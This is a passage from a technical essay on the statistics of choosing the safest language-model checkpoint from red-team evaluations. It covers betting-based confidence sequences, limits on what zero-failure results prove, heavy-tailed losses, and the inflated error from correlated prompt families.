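A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value together with a chosen probability. The evaluators can therefore check it after every prompt and stop whenever they like. A simple version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, appears in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it to certify how often a model's output breaks a requirement. After n samples, the interval extends on either side of the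 observed rate by

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/ε)/(2n)),

where ε is the permitted error. Like the textbook bandit rule, the formula allows for the largest possible variance, so separating failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5 percent takes about 930,000 prompts per model.

Betting methods largely avoid this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes fair bets against a hypothesis, such as "this model fails on 1 percent of prompts". If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the evaluators reject the hypothesis. The values they haven't rejected form the confidence sequence. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, showed that these intervals adapt to scores with a small variance. Shekhar and Ramdas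 (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, proved that their width is within a constant factor and a logarithmic term of the best possible. For pass-or-fail scores, the method in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) needs the same small amount of computation in every round.

Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, apply betting directly to two streams of pass-or-fail results. In each round, the gambler's money is multiplied by the ratio between the probability of the results under the estimated failure rates and their probability under the closest pair of rates that the hypothesis allows. If the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the safer model is no better than its rival, the money grows by about 0.15 percent per round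 on average and takes about 2,050 rounds to reach 20 dollars. A developer who accepts an indifference zone can instead bet against the claim that the safer model is worse by at least 0.004, which takes only about 650 rounds. Both figures assume that the gambler guessed the true failure rates at the start. Learning them along the way takes longer, but the chance of error stays below 5 percent even if the guesses are bad.

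The table compares methods that guarantee an error probability of at most 5 percent for independent pass-or-fail scores. The prompt counts are for the two models that fail on 0.1 and 0.5 percent of prompts, with δ = 0.004 for methods that use a margin.

| Method | What the developer has to know | Average evaluations, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Play-the-winner, lead of 735 passes | Nothing more | 1,270 |
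| Betting, with the margin | Good guesses of the rates, for speed only | 1,300 |
| Betting, no margin | Good guesses of the rates, for speed only | 4,100 |
| Triangle with a variance ceiling | Both models fail on at most 1 percent | 5,000 |
| Sampling in rounds, lead of 185 passes | Nothing more | 92,500 |
| Hoeffding intervals, no margin | Nothing more | 1.9 million |

A robotics experiment gives a rough comparison of exact methods with normal approximations. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present STEP, a sequential test for comparing two control policies that either succeed or fail at a task. STEP requires a maximum number of trials in advance. It then calculates, for each round, which results can end the test without exceeding the permitted error, whatever success rate two equally good policies share. In one simulated task,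 the policies succeeded 0 and 3 percent of the time. With a permitted error of 1 percent, STEP reached the right decision after 225 trials per policy, a betting test by Turner and Grünwald after 329, and a test based on the normal approximation after 417. This is a single set of results, but larger simulations in the paper also found the normal approximation slow when success rates were close to 0 or 1. The paper's normal-theory test kept its errors below the limit, whereas the Kim-Nelson procedure stops too early because it depends on an early variance estimate.

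Betting methods are already used to evaluate language models. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to bound a single model's average risk while evaluators choose which samples to label. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers audits in which testers choose each new test based on earlier results. For comparisons among more candidates, *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) approximates the rare events with a Poisson process. In experiments, this made the calculations 6 to 12 times faster but increased the number of samples by 1 to 13 percent.

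### How small can δ be?

Even an exact procedure can't choose between two models if neither ever fails during the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result can show about a single model. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier of two possible kinds. If the riskier kind fails at rate p and the safer kind at half that rate, a clean result on n prompts has a likelihood ratio of

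((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

A model that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts in the AdvBench test set as one that fails on 0.05 percent. Someone who thought the two kinds of model equally likely would, after a clean run, lower the probability of the riskier kind from 50 to 44 percent. The test is much more informative when the failure rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, because 458 clean prompts are then enough to cut the odds of the riskier kind tenfold.

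Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the strongest evidence any one result can provide under a given budget. With 100,000 prompts, a result with no failures can't halve the odds that a model has the riskier failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly one failure in 72,000 prompts. No affordable increase in the size of the test set will certify such a model.

If two models both finish without a failure, their scores are equal and the comparison doesn't show which is safer. For example, if one model fails on 0.1 percent of prompts and another on 0.05 percent, both get through 520 prompts without a failure about 46 percent of the time. The developer then has to guess, and wrong guesses alone lead to the wrong choice in about 23 percent of all runs.

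The same reasoning sets a minimum δ for every possible procedure. In the easiest case, the best model never fails and its rival fails at rate δ. The rival then passes all N prompts with probability (1 − δ)ᴺ, and a developer who breaks the tie with a coin toss chooses wrongly half the time. Keeping the probability of a wrong choice below 5 percent requires δ to be at least about 2.3/N. If the best model sometimes fails, δ has to be larger. The last column below assumes that the best model fails half as often as its rival and that the developer compares totals after N prompts.

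| Prompts per model | Smallest δ if the best model never fails | Smallest δ if it fails half as often as its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.44 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,100 | 0.11 points | 0.39 points |
| 100,000 | 0.0023 points | 0.0081 points |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is too few for a margin of one extra successful attack per thousand, even in the easiest case. A margin of one in 100,000 would take at least 230,000 prompts per model.

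Picking the safer of two models takes fewer prompts than proving that they differ. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 3,679 prompts per model, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of success. Picking the better model with 95 percent probability takes about 1,600 per model, because the developer has to choose one anyway and doesn't need the option of calling the evidence insufficient.

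The developer can also make failures more common in testing. Failure rates depend on the attacks and the judge as well as on the model, so stronger attacks or a judge that flags borderline responses can raise the rates enough that a few thousand prompts are sufficient. The new test must still separate the models. Kaur points out that an attack which succeeds 90 percent of the time against safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence about which models are safe.

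## Does the guarantee survive heavy-tailed scores?

Pass-or-fail scoring counts every successful attack as one failure, whether the model wrote an insulting joke or working malware. A developer who cares about the difference can instead score each response by the harm it would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates yearly risk from the number of misuse attempts, their chance of success and the expected damage per success. If evaluators replace the expected damage with the damage from each attack, the scores no longer have an obvious upper limit. Losses in agent tasks are probably similar, since an agent that handles payments would lose nothing on most tasks and a great deal on a few.

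The number of attempts before a jailbreak also has no upper limit, but here a higher number is safer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k. Across all the prompts, the share that have not yet succeeded after k attempts falls only like k^(−b), because a few prompts have tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every prompt jailbroke it within the attempt budget, so it had no such group of prompts.

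The exponent b determines whether the number of attempts has a finite average and variance. If success rates are uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, b is 1 and the average is infinite. If b is above 1 but no more than 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the clean power law and instead fits log-normal rates across prompts, which would still give a heavy tail but a finite variance. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks mostly come early, so an average would depend largely on the few prompts that take many attempts.

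A distribution is light-tailed if its extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast. *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation* (Shi, Peng and Tuffin, 2024) uses the formal condition that the average of exp(θX) is finite for all θ in some interval around zero. Normal, Poisson and geometric distributions meet this condition, so the number of attempts on a single prompt is light-tailed even when the number across prompts isn't. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. The log-normal is a mild case, with a finite variance. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), and if a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the σ² in the earlier formulas doesn't exist.

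### When δ shrinks

If the variance is finite, the guarantee still holds in the limit as δ goes to zero. As δ shrinks, the Kim-Nelson triangle grows, so the running sum takes more steps inside it and each step becomes tiny relative to the triangle's height. A version of the central limit theorem for whole paths implies that the sum then behaves increasingly like Brownian motion, whatever the distribution of its steps.

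*Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* uses this argument to prove that Frazier's procedure keeps its guarantee as δ approaches zero, for independent scores with finite, known variances. The guarantee can fail at larger δ. In two simulations designed to be difficult, with 100 candidates and the best candidate's variance 100 times that of the others, the procedure missed its 90 percent target until δ became small.

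The variance estimate S² from a fixed first stage of fifty rounds is equally poor however small δ is, so the first stage has to grow as δ shrinks, or the evaluators have to keep updating S². The stopping rule proposed in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions* (Dong and Zhu, 2016) keeps updating S² and also requires at least 1/δ scores before it can stop.

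They compare this limit with two others, for the simple case of taking n scores from each of two candidates and picking the one with the higher average. In the large-deviations regime, δ stays fixed and α shrinks. The developer then has to rule out increasingly unlikely chance errors in the averages, for which the normal approximation is least reliable. The sample size depends on a rate G(δ), calculated from the full score distributions, such that the probability of a wrong choice is at most exp(−nG(δ)). This bound requires light-tailed scores. In the moderate-deviations regime, both δ and α shrink, with ln(1/α) growing more slowly than 1/δ, and the variances are again enough to set the sample size.

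Dong and Zhu tried all three formulas on two problems. In the first, both candidates had exponentially distributed scores, with means of 1 and 0.909. In the second, one candidate always scored 0.008, and the other scored 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α.

| What shrinks | Scores per candidate | Exponential scores, 5% target | Rare high scores, 1% target |
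|---|---|---|---|
| δ | z²(σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ² | 598 scores, 5.0% error | 111 scores, 10.6% error |
| α | ln(1/α)/G(δ) | 1,320 scores, 0.7% error | 477 scores, 0.15% error |
| Both | 2 ln(1/α)(σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ² | 1,325 scores, 0.7% error | 188 scores, 1.6% error |

The normal approximation works almost perfectly for exponential scores, which are skewed but light-tailed. In the second problem it misses the target by a factor of ten, because one lucky score of 1 among 111 puts the worse candidate ahead. The approximation's leading error is proportional to δ times the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the scores are. The next term is proportional to δ² and includes the kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails. A smaller δ therefore reduces the error, but how small it must be depends on tail features the developer hasn't measured.

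The formula for shrinking α kept the error below its target in both problems, but Dong and Zhu knew the distributions and could calculate G(δ). The rate is also a rough summary at realistic sample sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that with several rivals, it depends only on the one hardest to tell from the best, so it doesn't reflect how many others there are.

### A loss that hasn't happened yet

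Suppose a developer tests two payment agents for how much money each loses per task. X loses $2.00 on average and Y loses $2.50, both with a variance of 90. The developer sets δ = $0.40 and α = 0.05. Now suppose X also loses $10,000 on one task in 10,000. That adds $1 to its average loss, which makes Y the better agent by $0.50.

The Kim-Nelson procedure would pick the worse agent in more than four runs out of five. A first stage of 50 rounds almost never includes the large loss, so S² comes out near 180 when the true value is above 10,000. The procedure then eliminates Y near round 1,550 on average, and there is about an 86 percent chance that the large loss has not happened by then.

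No procedure can solve this problem in general. In *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, Glynn and Juneja (2018) consider any procedure that guarantees an error probability of at most α, with α below one half, whenever the best candidate leads by more than δ. They prove that if the guarantee covers a rich enough class of distributions, the expected number of evaluations is infinite for every set of candidates in the class, including those with well-behaved scores.

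A class is "rich enough" if, for every distribution in it, the class also contains distributions that are almost impossible to tell apart from that one but have means arbitrarily far away. This requires unbounded scores but not heavy tails, since the class of all light-tailed distributions with no upper limit is rich enough. The class of normal distributions is not, because moving a normal distribution's mean far visibly changes most of its scores. Kim and Nelson's theorem therefore still holds, but only because it assumes normality.

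The proof measures how hard it is to tell two distributions apart with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, H. This is the average amount that one score adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. If changing X's distribution would reverse the correct choice, any procedure with the guarantee must satisfy

expected evaluations of X ≥ ln(1/(2.4α))/H.

In the example, the change moves a probability of 10⁻⁴ to a loss of $10,000 and multiplies the probability of every ordinary loss by 0.9999. H is therefore −ln(0.9999), or about 10⁻⁴. With α = 0.05 the numerator is 2.12, so the procedure needs at least about 21,000 evaluations of X.

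The developer also has to consider a loss of $100,000 with probability 10⁻⁵. It adds the same $1 to the average, but raises the minimum to 212,000 evaluations. A loss of $1 million with probability 10⁻⁶ raises it to 2.1 million, and the minimum keeps growing without limit as the loss gets larger and proportionally rarer. A procedure whose guarantee covers all these possibilities therefore needs an infinite expected number of evaluations, even if the agent being tested is the original X and the large loss never occurs.

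When scores are losses, X, the model that looks safest, can never be cleared, because it may have a rare, disastrous loss that the evaluations haven't shown. This isn't a problem for Y, because an unseen disaster would only make Y worse, and Y can't have negative losses that would offset it.

The problem is reversed when the score is the number of attempts before a jailbreak, because the long tail is then on the safe side. The model that appears weaker may resist millions of attempts on a few prompts, so the evaluators can never safely eliminate it. Schaeffer and colleagues also lack data on such rare successes, since they can't measure a success rate below one over the number of attempts. They estimate the lower rates by fitting a distribution to all the prompts and extrapolating, which requires an assumption about the tail.

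The limit in δ and the infinite sample size are compatible. The first result fixes the candidates and then shrinks δ, so the sample eventually contains many of the rare losses, while the second fixes δ and allows the rare loss to be arbitrarily rare. Shrinking α instead doesn't help. Glynn and Juneja also prove that, for the same classes, a procedure that meets its target only in the limit of small α needs more than any fixed multiple of ln(1/α) evaluations. The rate G(δ) exists for light-tailed scores, but nobody can estimate it reliably enough from the scores alone.

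### What the developer has to know in advance

Bounded scores escape the theorem. If the payment system blocks any loss above $500, a hidden disaster can add $1 to the average only if it happens at least once in 500 tasks, and ordinary testing will find it. Glynn and Juneja give a version of the earlier fixed-sample rule for scores between 0 and 1 that works for any upper limit b. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs

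(2b²/δ²) ln((k−1)/α)

scores from each candidate. For five agents and δ = $0.40, that is 13.7 million tasks each.

A bound on a moment, meaning the average of some power of the losses, also works. Suppose the developer knows that the average squared loss is at most K = 100, which is true of the original X and Y. Then a loss of size u has probability at most 100/u² and adds at most 100/u to the average. The $10,000 loss could add at most a cent. A hidden loss that adds a dollar must be $100 or less and happen at least once in a hundred tasks, so the lower bound falls from 21,000 evaluations to about 210.

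The developer can use such a bound by capping the losses, counting any loss above u as u. This lowers a candidate's average by at most K/(4u). Truncation, which counts those losses as zero, can lower it by as much as K/u.

Glynn and Juneja combine capping with elimination in rounds, adapting a method from research on bandits. With a bound K on the average squared loss, the rule in round m is as follows. Let ℓ = ln(π²m²k/(3α)). Cap each candidate's jth loss at √(Kj/ℓ), average the capped losses, and drop every candidate whose average is above the lowest by at least

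5√(Kℓ/m).

The cap rises as scores accumulate, so its effect on the average fades. The logarithm ℓ makes the guarantee hold across all rounds together. On the average path, a candidate that trails by Δ is eliminated after about 25Kℓ/Δ² rounds, and the proven bound on the expected number of rounds is roughly four times that. With five candidates and K = 100, one that trails by $4 would last about 3,450 rounds, and one that trails by $0.40 would last about 501,000.

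The rule can be adapted to losses with infinite variance. If the developer can bound only the average of each loss raised to the power 1.5, the number of samples it needs grows like 1/Δ³ instead of 1/Δ².

Median-of-means is another robust estimate. For each pair of agents, the evaluators split the paired differences into five equal blocks, average each block, and take the median of the five averages, so one enormous loss can distort only one block. The median keeps each rival's error within the usual 1.25 percent if each block average has the wrong sign at most 11.4 percent of the time. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives the required block size from the variance alone. The developer then picks the agent that wins all its comparisons.

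The table compares how much sampling these rules require for five agents, with α = 0.05 and δ = $0.40. The first row assumes a variance of 100.

| What the developer relies on | Rule | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal losses | Bechhofer's procedure | 5,800 |
| Average squared loss at most 100 | Losses capped at $500, Bernstein's inequality | 18,600 |
| Average squared loss at most 100 | Median of five block averages | 48,000 |
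| Average squared loss at most 100 | Plain average, Chebyshev's inequality | 99,000 |
| Average squared loss at most 100 | Elimination with a rising cap | 3,450 to 501,000 |
| Average squared loss at most 100 | Losses capped at $125, Hoeffding's inequality | 3.4 million |
| No loss above $500 | Plain average, Hoeffding's inequality | 13.7 million |

Heavy-tailed losses can be handled with fewer evaluations than the worst rows of the table show. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the cap on losses, while Bernstein's also uses the variance, which reduces the number of evaluations to about three times that needed for normal losses. The elimination rule uses more evaluations than necessary to separate close rivals, but it removes bad models early.

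All the middle rows depend on K, which red-teamers can't get from the scores. An average squared loss calculated from 10,000 tasks is unlikely to include a loss that happens once in a million tasks. In some computer simulations, engineers can derive a moment bound from the simulation's equations. Red-teamers have no equations for the damage an attack might do, so they would need to get K from outside the test, for example from limits on what the agent can access.

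Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, ask what could replace a known moment bound. They study regret, the total reward lost by trying inferior options, so their results don't directly give a selection guarantee. Their condition is that at most a√(pv) of the best option's mean can be hidden in a rare event of probability p, where a is a constant and v is essentially the variance of the remaining rewards. After about 1/p tries, the event has typically not occurred and √(pv) is roughly the standard error of the average, so the noise in the observed rewards indicates the scale of what could be missing from the mean.

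The condition allows Pareto rewards with infinite variance, as long as their tail index is bounded away from 1. A version for losses would rule out the altered X unless a were at least about 10, because √(pv) is only about 10 cents, against its hidden dollar. The developer would still have to know a. Do and Nguyen prove that no strategy that lacks the constants can keep regret logarithmic for every problem that meets the condition.

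### Experiments with heavy tails

Much of the theory of selection assumes sub-Gaussian scores, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration* (Li, Fan and Hong, 2025) assumes only that the variances share an upper bound. It studies a family of fixed-budget methods, including UCB-E, that select the candidate evaluated most often. If the best candidate leads by a fixed margin, the probability of correct selection does not shrink toward zero as the number of candidates grows, even if the budget grows only in proportion to that number.

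The experiments used between 32 and 32,768 candidates, with log-normal, Pareto and Student's t scores that all had a variance of about 1. In the hardest setting, the best candidate led by 0.1 and the budget was 100 evaluations per candidate. UCB-E still found the best candidate more than half the time with log-normal scores, however many candidates there were. UCB1, an older method, did steadily worse as the number of candidates grew. Its bonus for uncertain candidates depends on the total number of evaluations, so it kept spreading evaluations too evenly.

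In this setting, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of correct selection is below 10⁻⁷¹, far short of a 95 percent guarantee, so almost all the evidence that the method works comes from the simulations.

UCB-E also did better with log-normal and Pareto scores, which have a long tail on the high side, than with Student's t scores, which have one on both sides. Li and colleagues suggest that a few very low early scores can stop the best candidate from being sampled again. A safety score equal to minus the loss has its long tail on the low side, so I expect selection by losses to be harder than selection in most of these experiments.

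Heavy tails may be less of a problem for a developer with only five checkpoints. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which procedures designed for normal scores sometimes worked well under heavy tails with fewer than about 20 candidates, but lost a lot of accuracy with around 500. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that one of them gets an extreme score at the wrong moment. These tests are reassuring about tails that show up in the sample, but not about the altered X.

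### What capping gives up

Capping losses at $500 lowers X's average from its true value of $3.00 to about $2.05, so the developer picks it over Y, which averages $2.50. The cap does no harm if the average squared loss really is at most 100, because then an agent like X can't exist. But if that bound is wrong, the cap removes exactly the losses that made X the worse choice. A severity scale from 1 to 10 has the same effect less visibly, because anything beyond the worst case its designers imagined also scores 10. That seems a serious drawback when evaluating catastrophic misuse.

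Evaluators can count the losses above the cap separately, as a pass-or-fail score, though this requires very large samples when such losses are very rare. They can also replace the average with a quantile, such as the loss that only 5 percent of tasks exceed. A quantile always exists, even when the mean is infinite, and a few enormous losses barely move it.

The theorem can also apply to quantiles. Glynn and Juneja extend it to any summary of the scores that a nearly undetectable change can move a long way, such as a quantile that falls in a gap between two clusters. Suppose an agent loses about $1 on most tasks and about $1,000 on 4.99 percent of them. The loss that 5 percent of tasks exceed is then close to $1. If the share of large losses rises to 5.01 percent, that figure jumps to nearly $1,000, but telling the two shares apart takes at least about 5 million tasks. The developer can avoid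 this problem by setting the margin in probability instead of dollars, for instance by comparing how often each agent loses more than $100. Neither measure would detect the altered X's one loss in 10,000.

A tail average, such as the mean of the worst 5 percent of losses, does reflect the size of a disaster. The $10,000 loss raises it by about $20, compared with $1 for the ordinary average. But evaluators still encounter that loss only once in 10,000 tasks, so the minimum of 21,000 evaluations applies if the loss changes which agent is better. A developer who selects on a tail average needs a real limit on losses before testing starts, such as a spending cap that the payment system enforces.

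## What does correlation between scores do to the guarantee?

So far each checkpoint has had its own random prompts, and all the scores have been independent. In real tests, evaluators usually send the same prompts to every candidate, so the candidates' scores rise and fall together, which helps the Kim-Nelson procedure. They also tend to write many prompts from one template, so a candidate's scores in neighbouring rounds resemble each other. This resemblance between rounds can push the error far above α without any visible sign in the results.

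### Giving every checkpoint the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for any model to resist. If A and B answer different prompts, B may look worse only because it happened to get more of the hard ones. If they answer the same prompts, that bad luck hits both and largely cancels when the evaluators subtract one score from the other. For two candidates' scores X and Y on one prompt,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

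Simulation engineers call this technique common random numbers. As Kim and Nelson explain, engineers expect the covariance to be positive but don't know its size, and many selection procedures have trouble handling an unknown covariance. The Kim-Nelson procedure needs no adjustment, because the variance of its paired differences already includes the covariance.

If both candidates have variance σ² and their scores have correlation ρ, the difference between their scores has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The triangle closes at round h²S²/δ², where S² is the estimate of that variance, so a correlation of 0.6 cuts the maximum number of rounds by 60 percent compared with uncorrelated scores. For A and B, the maximum falls from 3,257 rounds to about 1,310, and the average falls from 1,090 to about 440.

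Scores can't be so highly correlated when candidates have very different failure rates. Even if E fails on every prompt that A fails on, their correlation is only 0.51, because E also fails on many prompts that A passes. With a correlation of 0.5 between A and each of the other four checkpoints, choosing the safest takes about 1,800 evaluations, half the earlier total.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies how often language models name individual people in their answers, gives one indication of how high these correlations are in practice. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.26. Of the 190 pairs among the 20 answers to a prompt, 150 come from two different models, so this figure mostly reflects agreement between models. A correlation of 0.26 would reduce the average for A and B to about 800 rounds. Neighbouring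 checkpoints of one training run are probably more alike than four separate models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

Randomness in the models' own answers limits the correlation. *Measuring all the noises* calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sharing prompts can remove data noise from a comparison, but not prediction noise. Suppose 16 percent of prompts each break A half the time and the rest never do. Two identical copies of A answering the same prompts would then have a correlation of only 0.46. Averaging five answers per prompt would raise it to 0.81 but require five times as many evaluations per prompt, which is worthwhile mainly when new prompts are scarce.

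Malone and colleagues tested how shared randomness affects the original procedure and its variance-updating version, KN++. The table shows results for the slippage configuration, with a target of 95 percent. The first four columns of results come from 25 systems with normal scores and unequal variances. The last two come from four pass-or-fail systems, where the best passed 85 percent of the time and δ was 0.06.

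| Correlation | Kim-Nelson, observations | Correct | KN++, observations | Correct | KN++ on pass-or-fail scores, observations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,014 | 95.6% | 5,906 | 95.2% | 767 | 95.3% |
| 0.25 | 8,854 | 96.5% | 4,499 | 94.6% | 571 | 93.9% |
| 0.5 | 6,635 | 96.5% | 3,035 | 94.8% | 373 | 90.7% |
| 0.75 | 4,158 | 96.5% | 1,574 | 94.5% | – | – |

With normal scores, both procedures save a lot of sampling, and their success rates stay at or near the target. With pass-or-fail scores, the success rate falls as the correlation rises. Malone and colleagues attribute this partly to poor variance estimates, because the systems' scores become more alike. At a correlation of 0.5, the best system and a rival get different scores in only about 15 percent of rounds, and the first stage had just ten rounds.

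The five checkpoints have the same problem. With a correlation of 0.6, A's and B's scores differ in 6.6 percent of rounds, compared with 16.4 percent when their prompts are independent. A first stage of 50 rounds then contains only about three rounds in which the scores differ, and the bound on B's chance of eliminating A rises from 1.9 to about 4.6 percent. About 380 first-stage rounds would provide the 25 differing scores needed for a good variance estimate and lower the bound to about 1.5 percent. That first stage uses 1,900 evaluations across the five checkpoints, so sharing prompts still greatly reduces the total.

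Shared prompts don't make every selection procedure faster. Malone and colleagues also tried an unpublished procedure of Paulson's for pass-or-fail scores, which eliminates a system once its rivals have enough extra passes. With two systems, a correlation of 0.25 raised the number of observations from 248 to 261 and correct selections from 96.3 to 98.8 percent. The procedure requires the same lead however noisy the differences are, so lower noise makes it more accurate but no faster. The fixed-lead rules for rare failures would behave the same way.

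### When one round resembles the last

The same correlation that helps to compare models makes it harder to measure any average over the prompts. *Who Gets Named* collected 20 answers from each prompt, so its 2,400 answers estimated an overall rate only about as precisely as 407 independent ones would. A selection has the equivalent problem when several rounds use prompts from one template. If a role-play template works on B but not on A, ten variations of it may give A ten extra passes, although the evaluators have learned about only one attack.

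The quantity that matters is the long-run variance, which governs how much an average of many dependent scores varies. Alexopoulos and Kim (2005), in *Review of Advanced Methods for Simulation Output Analysis*, define it as

σ² + 2(R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …),

where σ² is the variance of one score and Rⱼ is the covariance between scores j rounds apart. For independent scores every Rⱼ is zero. When the covariances are positive, the ordinary sample variance is too small to describe the average, and the procedure's S² is an ordinary sample variance.

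Prompts written in families have a simpler formula. Suppose each family has m prompts and any two scores within a family have correlation ρ. The sum of m scores contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent prompts. Kish introduced it for surveys in 1965. The correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between families, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

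For the Kim-Nelson procedure, ρ has to be the correlation between paired differences within a family. The bound on a rival's chance of eliminating A is ½ exp(−h²S²/(2σ²)), and with dependent rounds the σ² in it becomes the long-run variance. S² still estimates the variance of one round. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. For five candidates and a large first stage, the bound becomes

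½ exp(−3.69/3.7) ≈ 0.18.

The table gives the same calculation for other families, with the permitted error in the first row.

| Prompts per family | Correlation of paired differences | Design effect | Chance that a rival trailing by δ eliminates the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 33% |

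In the example, B trails A by exactly δ, so 18 percent is close to B's actual chance of beating A. C, which had almost no chance of winning with independent prompts, now has a chance of about 4 percent. A developer who asked for an error rate of at most 5 percent would therefore pick the wrong checkpoint in roughly one run in five.

A longer first stage doesn't help, because it only makes S² a more precise estimate of the wrong variance. *Selection Procedures with Standardized Time Series Variance Estimators* (Goldsman and Marshall, 1999) describes the same failure in Rinott's two-stage procedure, where underestimating the variance leads to too few observations, which lowers the probability of correct selection.

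### How strong is the clustering in real tests?

Measured design effects range from negligible to very large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, many of them generated from the same rule. For each of 30 models, the correlation between scores on questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, and the design effect was about 40. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error for a model with 75 percent accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5. The test could then no longer distinguish three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

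Those correlations describe single models. When two models answer the same prompts, any difficulty a family poses to both cancels, so the correlation between their paired differences can be much lower. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures this correlation for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with its 14 subjects as the families. The median correlation was 0.001, but the median design effect was still 1.88 because each subject has about 859 questions. For two of the pairs, the design effect was 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between those models came mostly from particular subjects. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 14 subjects.

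The two exceptional pairs are the worrying ones for safety testing. If a developer has just trained one checkpoint to resist role-play attacks, nearly all of its advantage over its predecessor may come from role-play prompts. Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts can't cancel this effect, because the role-play template affects them differently.

Automated attacks show strong dependence too. In the prompt-injection figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded less than 80 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each with the same 17.8 percent chance as the first, the success rate would have passed 98 percent after 20. Most likely some targets fail within a few attempts and others withstand many, so repeated attempts on one target provide much less information than attempts on new ones.

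### Changing what counts as a round

The simplest remedy is to treat each family as a single round. The evaluators draw a family at random, run all its prompts on every surviving checkpoint, and record each checkpoint's average score. They calculate S² from these averages and apply the usual procedure, with n0 and r counting families. The rounds are independent if the families are. The averages are also closer to normal than single pass-or-fail scores, as long as the prompts within a family aren't near-copies.

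With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.3, the family averages for A and B have a paired variance of 0.1636 × 3.7/10, or 0.0605. B would remain in the selection for about 400 families, or 4,000 prompts, and the whole selection would take about 13,000 evaluations instead of 3,600. The 95 percent guarantee requires that many evaluations with such prompts. The original procedure would stop much sooner only because it underestimates the noise.

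Using just one prompt from each family avoids the extra evaluations but requires about 1,090 families to separate A and B. The better choice depends on what a new family costs. If writing a template costs c times as much as running one prompt on the surviving checkpoints, the cheapest number of prompts per family is

√(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

For c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, that is about seven.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, follows the same principle. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole families instead of single questions, so the number of families limits the precision. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters (here, families), because estimates from fewer tend to understate the variance. Fewer than 50 families can still work if the averages are roughly normal, because h² rises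 to compensate. However, a first stage of ten families makes every contest 44 percent longer than a first stage of 50.

A multi-turn conversation should count as one round, with a score of 0 if the attack succeeds at any turn. Similarly, when an automated attacker keeps revising its prompt, each goal gets one score after a fixed number of attempts. The developer has to choose δ for this score, since failures per conversation are more common than failures per turn. Sharing prompts across checkpoints also works less well, because the attacker adapts to each checkpoint's replies, and only the goal and the opening prompt stay the same.

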